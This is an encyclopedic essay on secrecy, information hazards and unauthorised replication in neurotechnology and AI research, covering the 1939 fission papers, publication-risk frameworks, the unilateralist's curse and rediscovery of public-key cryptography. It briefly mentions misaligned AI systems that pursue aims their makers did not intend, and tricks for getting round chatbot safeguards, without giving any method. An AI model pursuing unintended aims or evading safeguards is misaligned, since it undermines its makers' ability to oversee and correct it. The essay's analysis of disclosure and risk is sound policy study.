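# Secrecy and unauthorised replication in neurotechnology and AI research

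## What is kept secret, and why

Secrecy in neurotechnology and AI research means withholding some or all of a finding, dataset or working system from the public, usually so that others cannot use or reproduce it without the holder's consent. Companies, hospitals, university laboratories and governments all do this. Most academic work in both fields is still published openly, and few people object to that. The dispute is over a smaller set of results that could do harm if misused, and it is hard to settle because outsiders need much the same information to verify a result as to copy it.

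### The basic terms

*Neurotechnology* covers devices and methods that record, alter or model the activity of a nervous system. UNESCO, whose member states adopted a recommendation on the subject in November 2025, gives two examples: a headband that measures the brain's electrical activity by electroencephalography (EEG), and an implant that stimulates deep parts of the brain to relieve symptoms of diseases such as Parkinson's. The definition in the OECD's *Neurotechnology Toolkit* (2024) also includes devices and procedures that "emulate" neural systems. Under this definition, software that reproduces how part of someone's brain works is neurotechnology, even if it is never used on a patient.

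Brain research and AI contribute to each other. Artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, originated in simplified mathematical models of nerve cells from the 1940s. AI programs in turn find patterns in brain recordings that are too noisy for a person to read, and UNESCO credits new sensors combined with AI processing for a wave of consumer products, including games that respond to a player's neural signals. So a finding about how a brain circuit learns might help someone build a more capable AI system, and a better AI system might extract more information from an old brain recording than the person recorded agreed to share.

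Training an AI model adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the *model weights*, until the model's outputs improve. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model without repeating the training, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copy.

*Dual-use research* is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. An *information hazard* is a risk of harm from the spread of true information. The two often overlap, but some information hazards, such as a leaked password, do not involve research. A warning can also be an information hazard. Partnership on AI, which works with AI companies and researchers on common standards, asks whether a paper that explains how others might misuse its results could give them the idea.

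### Checking a result and copying it

"Replication" has two meanings in this debate, and people switch between them. *Checking replication* is repeating a study or test to find out whether its result is right. *Unauthorised replication* is reproducing a withheld result, system or model without the consent of those who hold it. Partnership on AI uses related words for both, praising openness for letting others reproduce experiments and recommending cautious release to make work harder for malicious people to replicate.

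Suppose a laboratory announced a program that turns the signals from an EEG headband into the words the wearer is silently thinking. To check whether it works, a sceptical scientist elsewhere would need to know where the electrodes sat, how the laboratory cleaned up the signals and which recordings it used for training. She would also like the code and the weights. An employer who wanted to monitor what staff are thinking (a use of neurotechnology that UNESCO has expressly raised concerns about) would need the same information, code and weights.

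The two lists differ in some ways. The scientist also wants the failures: the wearers for whom the program produced nonsense, the recordings that the laboratory threw out, and the score that pure guessing would have earned. The employer can ignore these, since he only needs one version that works well enough. The scientist may also not need to take anything home, because she could bring her own volunteers and run the test on the laboratory's computers. Most practical schemes for reconciling secrecy with scrutiny try to use differences like these, but the overlap is still large. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) say that a straightforward replication requires models, data and source code, which are also what a copyist would most like to steal.

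Holding back part of the material doesn't reliably stop copying either. Partnership on AI's list of things that could go wrong includes a scenario in which an organisation publishes the parts of a project it judges harmless, and a student works out the rest from them and makes it public.

### The reasons people give

People who keep research confidential mostly appeal to one or more of the following.

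- **Misuse.** Someone may use the result on purpose to hurt or exploit others.
- **Careless copying.** A copyist can do damage without meaning any. A competitor may rush out a similar system before anyone has built safeguards for it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of how the United States might restrict dangerous AI, are especially concerned with misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. A well-meaning developer could build one too. Some writers would extend this caution to instructions for making a conscious AI.
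- **Trade secrets.** A result that cost a great deal to obtain is worth more to a company while its rivals lack it.
- **Patients and research subjects.** Brain recordings can reveal a person's condition or state of mind, and so can indirect measures such as eye movements and heart rate. UNESCO wants explicit consent or another legal basis before anyone collects or shares such data, with an exception for life-threatening emergencies.
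- **Unseen test questions.** An AI model that met the questions during its training can score well from memory. Testers therefore hold some questions back, which also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the questions were any good. (How much evaluators may report about their tests is a separate quarrel.)

Secrecy that protects patient confidentiality or keeps test questions unseen is fairly easy to recognise, because somebody can point to the person or test that needs protecting. Preventing misuse, preventing careless copying and protecting trade secrets are much harder to distinguish, because one decision not to publish serves all three purposes. Mark and Scher combine such reasons when they propose that developers release the most advanced models only once the government can vouch for their safety, to prevent catastrophe, misuse and a loss of national competitiveness.

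These reasons can conflict. If a company finds a cheaper way to train models, and no one can think of a harmful use for it, the company has a competitive reason to hide the method but no reason based on misuse. If it finds a way to make models behave more safely, concern about careless rivals is a reason to share the method as soon as possible, while concern about losing a commercial lead may be a reason to withhold it. When a company says it withheld something "for safety", outsiders can't tell from that statement which of these reasons decided it.

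In February 2019, OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2, then its newest language model, citing concerns about malicious applications. Whittlestone and Ovadya recount that some researchers supported the decision, while critics called it futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. Whittlestone and Ovadya themselves see a risk that laboratories will cite misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves, and they recommend established procedures for release decisions so that the public does not have to take a laboratory's word. Partnership on AI describes the same risk with a hypothetical company that protects its intellectual property under the guise of social responsibility.

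However, a company can profit from withholding something that is dangerous, so a commercial motive does not show that the danger is invented. Self-interest can also favour publication. Partnership on AI mentions academics who must publish to keep their careers going, and companies that give software away to become the supplier everyone depends on.

### What openness is for

All these reasons for secrecy conflict with a norm that scientists learn early. The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic statement of it in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), where he argued that four norms hold science together. *Universalism* requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, regardless of the claimant's nationality, race or standing. *Communism*, in his unpolitical sense, makes findings the common property of the scientific community. *Disinterestedness* means that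 institutions deter scientists from bending results to their own advantage, whatever their private motives. *Organised scepticism* means suspending judgement until the evidence and logic have passed scrutiny.

Merton calls secrecy the "antithesis" of common ownership. The only property a discoverer keeps in a discovery is recognition, which depends on publishing. Merton mentions that others admired Henry Cavendish for his talent but disapproved of his failure to communicate important discoveries.

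The norm lets researchers build on each other's work and, more importantly here, check it. Merton thought fraud was nearly absent from science because experts could verify each other's results, not because scientists were more honest than other people. His view of scientific honesty looks too optimistic after decades of retractions and failed replications, but the argument does not depend on it. If outside checking keeps researchers honest, a laboratory that withholds its methods is asking the public to trust its character, which Merton thought nobody had good reason to do.

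More recent defenders of openness add reasons specific to AI. Partnership on AI says that it helps outsiders find a project's errors and work on defences. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that restricting publication could leave control over AI with a few wealthy groups and nations. They also concede that practice never matched the norm of openness, since few AI laboratories always publish systems that others can simply run, and that laboratories often withhold them for commercial or practical reasons unrelated to safety.

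### The fission papers of 1939–40

Scientists had long kept their results secret until they were ready to publish, so that nobody could use a hint to overtake them. In 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then living in New York, wanted physicists to keep a different kind of secret. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history of the episode, traces what happened through letters and interviews.

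In January 1939 news reached New York that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. Leo Szilard took this seriously at once. Enrico Fermi, who led the experiments at Columbia University, thought it unlikely and answered the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. He warned of bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments" and promised to send a cable if the Americans decided on any steps. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

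The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently and had already sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Szilard and his friend Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to ask for a delay. When the French note appeared, Fermi concluded that no secret was left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the crucial figure, the *number* of neutrons per fission. At the end of March his circle cabled a plan to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals, to fix the date of each discovery, but the journals would delay printing, and manuscripts would circulate only among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists backed the plan. Joliot's team replied that it was very reasonable but came too late, and soon afterwards said that they would publish. In April *Nature* printed their estimate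 of three to four neutrons per fission. The French had measured the figure that Columbia was withholding themselves, without any leak or theft (this is *rediscovery*). The Columbia group then gave up and released its own papers.

Accounts differ on why Joliot refused. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history, blames a letter that reached the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the plan. The French team's cable cites a press report of 24 February about neutron work in Washington. That work concerned a harmless side effect, but from Paris it looked as if the secret was out. Weart adds Joliot's belief in open science, the fear of losing priority and with it funding for nuclear power, and doubt that everyone would honour a pact that, as far as the French could tell, came from two refugees. In a letter later that April,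 in the papers of Joliot and Szilard, Joliot accepted an agreement in principle but insisted that it would work only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question. It is hard to fault him on this, since one refusal was enough to defeat the plan even when only two groups in the world were doing this kind of experiment.

The French estimate was too high (the true value is about 2.5), but it persuaded physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. *New report* (2015), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarises its study of Szilard, says that Joliot's publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Weart claims, more cautiously, that it prompted officially supported research into nuclear energy in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

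Szilard tried again in 1940, one paper at a time. He held back his own reactor calculations and persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to delay a paper which, without Turner realising it, described the easiest route to a bomb. Columbia also withheld a measurement by Fermi and Herbert Anderson showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and would therefore suit a reactor. German physicists measured carbon too, got it wrong, and turned to deuterium, but could never obtain enough of it. The American figure would have shown them their mistake if it had been published, so the overlap between checking and copying helped those keeping the secret. How much difference this made is uncertain. Weart writes only that publication might conceivably have altered the course of the war. MIRI judges that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project but may have mattered little, since the project fell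 far behind for unrelated reasons.

The American government had not yet required any of this. When Szilard pressed its uranium committee in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. They did so through Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, who asked journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. By the summer, that committee controlled which fission papers appeared in the United States. Congress wrote nuclear secrecy into law only after the war.

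Szilard had worried that silence would harm young physicists without a reputation, and had proposed paying them for it. Breit responded by promising eventual publication with the original dates. Two papers on the discovery of plutonium that Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted in early 1941 were published in April 1946, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024), which draws on the editor's letters. Seaborg and his co-author Edwin McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

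## Judging whether a finding is dangerous to publish

Authors can miss the danger in their own work, as Louis Turner did when he failed to realise that his 1940 paper described the easiest route to an atomic bomb. They can also exaggerate it, so researchers in biosecurity and AI policy have drawn up questions to ask about a finding before publication. No set of questions can replace judgement, but working through one makes it harder to skip awkward issues, such as whether the people who need a warning could act on it.

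### What exactly would do the harm

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) sorts hazards partly by the form in which the information is communicated. Three of his types matter for most decisions about publishing.

- A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In AI, a file of model weights is the nearest equivalent.
- An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. The idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes a mere demonstration that something is possible makes others more likely to succeed at it.
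- An *attention hazard* comes from pointing at something that is already public. People who want to do harm have countless options and don't know which would work best, so a discussion among experts about the most worrying one saves them a search.

Holding back details helps against a data hazard but does little against an idea hazard, because the paper's title may give the idea away. "It's all in the literature already" is an incomplete defence, because drawing attention to published information can also be dangerous (an attention hazard). *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that such weapons must be useful and developed its own. Later, American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a bioweapons programme.

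Secrecy can also draw attention to an idea, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide it may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### How much the finding adds

Lewis and colleagues make three recommendations. Researchers should try to predict, before starting, which work will produce hazardous information. They should describe how, and how much, the information would help both good and bad actors. And they should disclose it in whatever way puts plausible bad actors at the greatest disadvantage.

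The reason for starting early is that a late attempt at secrecy publicises the very thing it is supposed to hide, as happened when a public row broke out over two papers on H5N1 bird flu that their authors had already written. To help researchers predict which work will be hazardous, they offer some rules of thumb:

- What counts is the capacity for harm that the finding adds to what is already widely available.
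- If a harmful project needs several pieces of knowledge, the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous one to publish. It may be a knack for some laboratory technique rather than a result.
- Information is especially hazardous if it can replace something else that bad actors lack, such as money or equipment.
- A finding that is harmless today can become hazardous once some technique gets cheaper.
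- Uncertainty about the danger is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating a hazard tends to cost more than overestimating it.

The danger of publishing a finding also depends on who might misuse it. If the bad actors are few and highly skilled, they probably already know any result that is easy to find, so publishing it mostly helps everyone else. If they are many and unskilled, most of them may be unable to find even an easy result on their own, so publishing it could help them.

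In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to control mouse populations reported that they had added a gene to the mousepox virus and that the altered virus killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so some critics thought the paper should never have been published. Others thought it was useful because it showed that vaccines alone might not be enough, which encouraged work on drugs. Lewis and colleagues think publication needed a stronger justification because the worst outcome was a threat to civilisation and the paper revealed much of the knowledge needed to cause it, though they don't say that publishing it was a mistake.

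The second case began in 2013, when researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence as a precaution because there was no treatment, but this also severely limited how many groups could work on one. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the bacterium, their tests contradicted the original findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins. Existing antitoxins apparently did neutralise the toxin, so the sequence had been withheld because of an error, and withholding it had made that error harder to find.

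### Turning the judgement into a decision

A laboratory that accepts all this still needs to decide who fills in which form and when. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) propose a procedure they designed for their own centre at RAND, an American research organisation. It covers *information hazards of concern*, meaning information that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat with broad consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

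1. While drafting a proposal, the lead researcher completes a short form on whether the project is likely to create or amplify a hazard, who could exploit it, how severe the harm might be and what benefits would be lost by not doing or not sharing the work. Answering "no" to the opening question ends the form.
2. Within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the midpoint, the team completes a longer form. It scores the likelihood of various risks from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain), and the consequences from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).
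3. The team averages each set of scores, converts the averages into "anchored" scores, and looks them up on a five-by-five grid.
4. The organisation's leadership weighs the grid's answer against the written explanations and the benefits, and can bring in a panel of experts for hard cases.
5. Before publication, the team completes both forms again, to catch hazards that nobody expected.

The grid sorts projects into four groups.

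| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restriction |
| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without the hazardous parts, such as the methodology or sensitive datasets |
| High | Proceed, but share results only with selected people who need to know |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

Atanda and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the grid, particularly for unlikely catastrophes. It puts a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same category, although the expected harm from the same disaster is a hundred times greater at 1%. They recommend calculating the expected harm directly in these cases. A more basic weakness is that the researchers score their own project and their employer makes the final decision. Atanda and colleagues concede in their working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, that self-regulation can fall short. The procedure's main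 value is probably the written record, which lets a later reviewer challenge specific judgments.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

A finding that helps attackers may help defenders even more. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine which side benefits more. It leaves aside the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth, so a finding that helps attackers more than defenders might still be worth publishing.

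The first factor in how much publication would help attackers is whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from other attackers. Researchers often add that another team will publish soon. Shevlane and Dafoe think that authors should ignore this and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This is sound advice for a journal's policy, since otherwise everyone publishes on the grounds that everyone else will. It is harder to accept for a single paper, because withholding it may protect nobody if a rival is about to publish.

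The danger also depends on whether attackers could use the knowledge. They have to come across the research and understand it, and they may also need a lot of money or more expertise to apply it. Some knowledge intended for defence is easy to use for attack. For example, the design of a detector can show how to evade it.

Publication matters most to people who are capable enough to apply a finding but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. A scientific insight helps skilled groups that were close to discovering it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, and model weights help those who cannot afford to train the model.

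Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. Warning them is redundant if the danger is obvious, but valuable if it is one hidden weakness among many. Three other factors apply only to defenders: how many more people would work on a solution after publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it would be to get it to everyone who needs it.

Software flaws do well on nearly all of these, and imitation by AI does badly.

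| Factor | Typical software flaw | AI that imitates a person's voice or writing |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Often, since flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries | Some states might, but few outsiders could have had the original insight |
| Does an effective solution exist? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Only in part, since detectors miss some fakes and flag some genuine messages |
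| Can the solution reach everyone? | Yes, often through automatic updates | With difficulty, because people would have to stop trusting a familiar voice |

Computer-security researchers tend to favour disclosure, usually after giving the software's maker time to prepare a patch. This works less well when a flaw is hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher with a computer-security background published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. In biology, a finding about a virus is safer to publish if someone can develop a treatment within a reasonable time, but there is still no vaccine against HIV after decades of trying. Nuclear engineering is the extreme case, since the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone defend against a nuclear weapon.

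Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They base this on examples from the GPT-2 period, not on measurements, so it should be a starting assumption at most. AI findings also differ in how easily the problems they reveal can be fixed. A trick for getting round a chatbot's safeguards resembles a software flaw if the company runs the model on its own computers, because the company can then fix the problem for every user at once. Nobody can do that if the model's weights are already public.

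They also advise authors to judge the line of research a paper belongs to. Some people thought GPT-2 was useless for propaganda because its output was hard to steer, but later research soon began to remove that limitation.

### What withholding costs

One reason to withhold a finding when in doubt is that a laboratory can still publish it later, but cannot undo publication. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, accepts this point but warns that applying it strictly would paralyse useful research. She includes the benefits lost by not publishing among ten factors that researchers should weigh.

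One of those benefits is that others can check whether the result is right. In 2020 a team at Google Health reported in *Nature* that its AI system could detect breast cancer in medical images. That October the journal published a response by 31 scientists, who said the team had revealed too little about its code and testing for anyone to check the claim. Their lead author, Benjamin Haibe-Kains of the University of Toronto, called the study "more an advertisement for cool technology", according to MIT Technology Review's *AI is wrestling with a replication crisis*. The Google team maintained that its written description was detailed enough for others to replicate the work with non-proprietary software. The critics answered that such a description can hide a great deal of complexity and that small differences in code can greatly change the results, as *Deep learning applied to computational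 mechanics* (2022) recounts.

The critics had the stronger argument in this exchange. They were complaining about proprietary technology rather than a precaution against misuse, but outside scientists lose the ability to check a result whatever the reason for secrecy. In medicine, patients can then receive a diagnosis from a system that works less well than its makers believe.

Sharing habits have changed unevenly since then. In 2020 only about 15% of AI studies shared their code, according to a report that MIT Technology Review cites. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, the share of papers submitted with code rose from under half to around three quarters after the organisers introduced a checklist in 2019. Sharing has grown more slowly in medical AI. In *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2026) searched more than 2,600 papers from 2018 to 2024 for signs of public data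 and shared code, and found that 74% used private data or did not share code. Sharing had increased at specialist conferences, but fewer than 20% of the papers from PubMed, the main database of medical research, linked to code. Wu, Wu and Sun still cite the Google system as one whose results are nearly impossible to verify.

Keyword searches are crude. When Wu and colleagues checked 30 papers by hand, half used public data, but the keyword search had found only a third. Only 23% shared code by either method, so counting datasets more accurately would not change the overall result much. Wu and colleagues also mention studies of AI systems for detecting COVID-19 and predicting premature birth in which information from the test data had leaked into the training, making the systems look better than they were. Outsiders can hardly find such mistakes without the code and data.

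Much of this secrecy protects patients, and companies aren't to blame for all of it. Wu and colleagues found that papers written entirely by industry researchers mentioned public datasets more often than academic papers did, perhaps because research hospitals can use their own private records. Haibe-Kains suggested letting a few independent auditors see the data and verify results for everyone else.

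### When several people hold the same finding

This section has so far assumed a single decision-maker, but often several people or laboratories know the same thing and any of them can publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that such a group will publish too often even if every member is careful and means well.

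Suppose that releasing a finding would do more harm than good, and that *n* people hold it. Each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging release to be safe. If they judge independently, the probability that all of them get it right is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the probability that at least one releases it is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *p* = 5% and *n* = 20, the group's risk is 64%. To bring it down to 5%, each holder would have to err only about 0.26% of the time. The most optimistic member decides the outcome, whatever the average member thinks.

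The 64% is correct only if the holders make their mistakes independently. Colleagues who read the same evidence and attend the same meetings tend to make the same mistakes. If their judgements always agreed, the risk would stay at 5%. For real groups, the risk is probably somewhere in between.

Connor Leahy, a programmer, reproduced the full GPT-2 model while OpenAI was withholding it. Crootof reports that he planned to release his copy but decided against it to encourage responsible norms. Two master's students at Brown University released their own version anyway, according to Shevlane and Dafoe, to show that withholding the model was futile.

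The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. If everyone who holds a finding can veto its publication, the most pessimistic person decides, and the group withholds too much. This could easily happen to a paper that needs the approval of every co-author and funder.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to do this.

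- **Talk first.** The holders pool their evidence and reasoning. This is no help if they don't know about each other, or if sharing the evidence is itself the hazard.
- **Discount one's own optimism.** A holder who thinks release is safe imagines that all the others have looked at the question and decided against it, and asks whether she would still go ahead. In one version of the model, the benefit she needs to see before acting nearly doubles when the number of holders goes from two to four.
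- **Defer in action.** The holders can keep their opinions but follow existing rules or a majority vote. If a vote is impossible, each can act on a guess about how it would have gone. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference the following year agreed on guidelines.

Deferring to the group can suppress a warning the public needs. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing that the American position in Vietnam was hopeless. Most others with access would presumably have voted against him. They concede that history may not favour their principle, and a forum post titled *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, that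 past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons, and that the vote could include outsiders who would have backed Ellsberg.

Including outsiders is the most promising reply, but outsiders cannot judge a document they have not seen. Insiders are also poor judges of whether to expose their own organisation. Bostrom himself quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz as saying that access to secrets is the main source of power for many who have it. It seems better to apply the principle strictly to instructions for causing harm and loosely to evidence of wrongdoing or danger, because a person can often report that a system is unsafe without explaining how to build it. The two are harder to separate when the secret documents are themselves the evidence, as they were for Ellsberg.

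Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that a researcher who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later testing exists to catch mistakes. He thinks the curse matters most for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, which lack this safeguard. He considers future AI to fall into all three categories.

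### An invented finding, worked through

Suppose a university team has a program that uses recordings from a cheap EEG gaming headset to predict whether the wearer will develop dementia within five years. It identifies 80% of those who will and wrongly flags 10% of those who won't. Eight people in three laboratories have the method. A doctor might use it to offer early care, but an employer might use it to dismiss staff.

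The weights are a data hazard because anyone with them and a recording can run the program. The claim that gaming headsets carry this signal is an idea hazard, and redacting the methods section would not remove it. A press release would add an attention hazard by drawing insurers' attention to the finding.

*How much does it add?* Suppose hospitals can already make similar predictions from scans, but only with the patient's cooperation. The new program works on recordings that headset companies already hold, and it lets an employer make these predictions without hiring a neurologist. The hardest part to obtain is the set of recordings from people whose later diagnoses are known, which took the team years to collect. The hazard will grow as more people buy headsets.

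Atanda and colleagues designed their grid for biosecurity, so it applies only loosely to this project. If the team's final scores were 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences, the project would fall into the intermediate group, for which the advice is to publish without the methodology or the sensitive data.

*Who gains more?* A large headset company could probably discover the signal itself if it obtained medical records. A small employer could not, but it could run a finished program, so releasing the weights would help small employers most. Among the defenders, headset makers probably don't know about the problem, and could fix it as they would a software flaw, with an update that removes the signal before a recording leaves the device. An update would not fix recordings that companies have already sold. Crootof's factors also include whether the people harmed would ever find out, and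 an employee who loses her job over a secret brain reading probably would not.

*What harm would withholding do?* In a company with 1,000 staff, ten of whom will develop dementia within five years, the program would flag eight of those ten, along with 99 people who will stay healthy. An employer who trusted it would be wrong about 93% of the people it flagged. Publishing the error rates would help employees contest decisions based on the program and give employers a reason not to use it. Other scientists also need to test whether the 80% detection rate is real, because the case for secrecy depends on the program working.

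*Who else could release it?* If eight holders of a finding decide independently, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking that full release is safe, there is a 34% chance that at least one will release it. The three laboratories should agree on a plan before anyone submits a paper, and the plan should leave each member free to warn a regulator.

On these assumptions, the team should tell the headset makers first, give them a fixed period to prepare the update, and then publish the error rates and the fact that the signal exists. It should keep the weights and the labelled recordings private, and let outside scientists test the program on the team's own computers. If another laboratory is likely to release a working version within months, withholding the weights will achieve little, and it becomes urgent to get the update onto people's headsets.

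## Estimating how soon others will reproduce it

The advice on the invented dementia program depended on a guess about how long another laboratory would need to build its own. Most decisions to withhold a finding depend on such a guess, and often nobody writes it down. Secrecy can do a lot of good if replication would take ten years, but it mostly inconveniences honest scientists if replication would take only a few weeks, as it did for the neutron count that Columbia withheld in 1939.

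A withheld result can get out in several ways. Someone may rediscover it or piece it together from public clues. If it is an AI model that customers can use, a rival can train another model on its answers. An insider can also leak it or an outsider steal it. These routes differ greatly in speed, and a precaution against one often does not prevent the others. Securing a model's weights, for instance, does not stop a rival from having the same idea.

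### Rediscovery

A laboratory that keeps a discovery secret may never learn that others have rediscovered it. Reliable dates for both the original discovery and the rediscovery exist in only a few cases. One is public-key cryptography, a way for two people to exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key.

In the 1960s, the armed forces struggled to distribute secret keys. James Ellis worked on the problem at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls that nobody looked for a way to communicate securely without a shared secret because everyone thought it was impossible. He then came across a wartime report from the Bell telephone company, which proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. The system was impractical, but it showed that the receiver could take part in the scrambling.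 Once Ellis had seen that, he needed only a few minutes to prove that ordinary coded messages could, in principle, also be secured without a shared secret.

Finding a practical method took almost four years. Ellis was weak at number theory, so he left the search to others. In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a method based on prime numbers. The recipient multiplies two large primes and sends out only the product. Anyone can use the product to scramble a message, but unscrambling it requires the original primes, which are very hard to recover from the product. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, devised a way for two people to agree on a key by exchanging numbers publicly.

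Academics in America, who knew nothing of this work, then found the same things.

| Idea | Secret report | Public report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can be done in principle | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | Nearly six and a half years |
| The method using primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | About three and a half years |
| Agreeing on a key in the open | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Three months |

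The last gap is misleadingly short, because Williamson thought of his method long before he wrote it down. GCHQ did not disclose any of this until 1997, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. By then the rediscovered techniques had been public for two decades.

GCHQ took nearly four years to get from a proof that such a system was possible to a practical method using primes. Researchers who published openly took ten months to make the same step. One case can't prove much, but it fits Bostrom's point about idea hazards, since anyone with the right mathematics could work on the idea once Diffie and Hellman had published it. A laboratory that announces a result but withholds the method should therefore expect others to find the method sooner than they would have without the announcement.

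The secret inventors may also have missed some uses of their invention. Schneier writes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British never thought of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. He also claims that they did not see their invention as a solution to the problem of managing keys, but this is hard to reconcile with Ellis's own account, which begins with that problem.

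In AI, competitors sometimes reach the same level at almost the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a leading model on 5 February 2026, and Google followed two weeks later. The three models scored 155.3, 155.9 and 156.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining scores from many tests. Their margins of error overlapped. Similar scores don't show that the companies used the same methods, but an ability can be misused whichever method produced it. The companies may also have learned from each other's papers and former employees.

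The obstacles to rediscovering an AI secret depend on what the secret is. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which examines how governments could check compliance with a ban on certain research, Scher (2026) cites an estimate that about half of the technical innovations used in the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight high-end AI chips provide. Few consumers own that much, but a small research group can easily get it, and Scher knows of no way to find every such group. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so confirming that an idea is worth using in a leading model takes far more computing power. The necessary skills are also rare. Scher thinks the people who matter for work at the frontier probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

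A training trick will therefore probably not stay secret for long, but only someone with a large data centre can reproduce a finished frontier model. Both estimates could change as AI systems take over more of the research, because a laboratory can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow.

How soon others will reproduce a finding depends on how many groups could do the work, whether they already believe it can be done, and how much special equipment or data they would need. The dementia program's data would be hard to reproduce quickly because the recordings took years to collect.

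### Reconstruction from public clues

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested how much of a nuclear secret someone could reconstruct from the public record. The project became known as the Nth Country Experiment, after American officials' worry about the "Nth country", the unknown next government to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the little that the government has declassified about it.

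Livermore gave the task to two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to design a weapon that would give a small nation some influence in foreign affairs, using only unclassified sources and ordinary computer support. A committee of laboratory staff supervised them only in writing, because a reaction in conversation might have revealed that they were on the right track.

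The physicists had a complete first design by the end of 1965 and a final one a year later. In April 1967 the laboratory held a "hypothetical test", and staff eventually told them that the device would have exploded with a force comparable to the Hiroshima bomb. The work took about three person-years over three calendar years. They could have finished sooner with the easier of the two designs used in 1945, but they chose the harder one, partly because they found it more interesting. Two reviewers remarked that a government in a hurry might have chosen differently.

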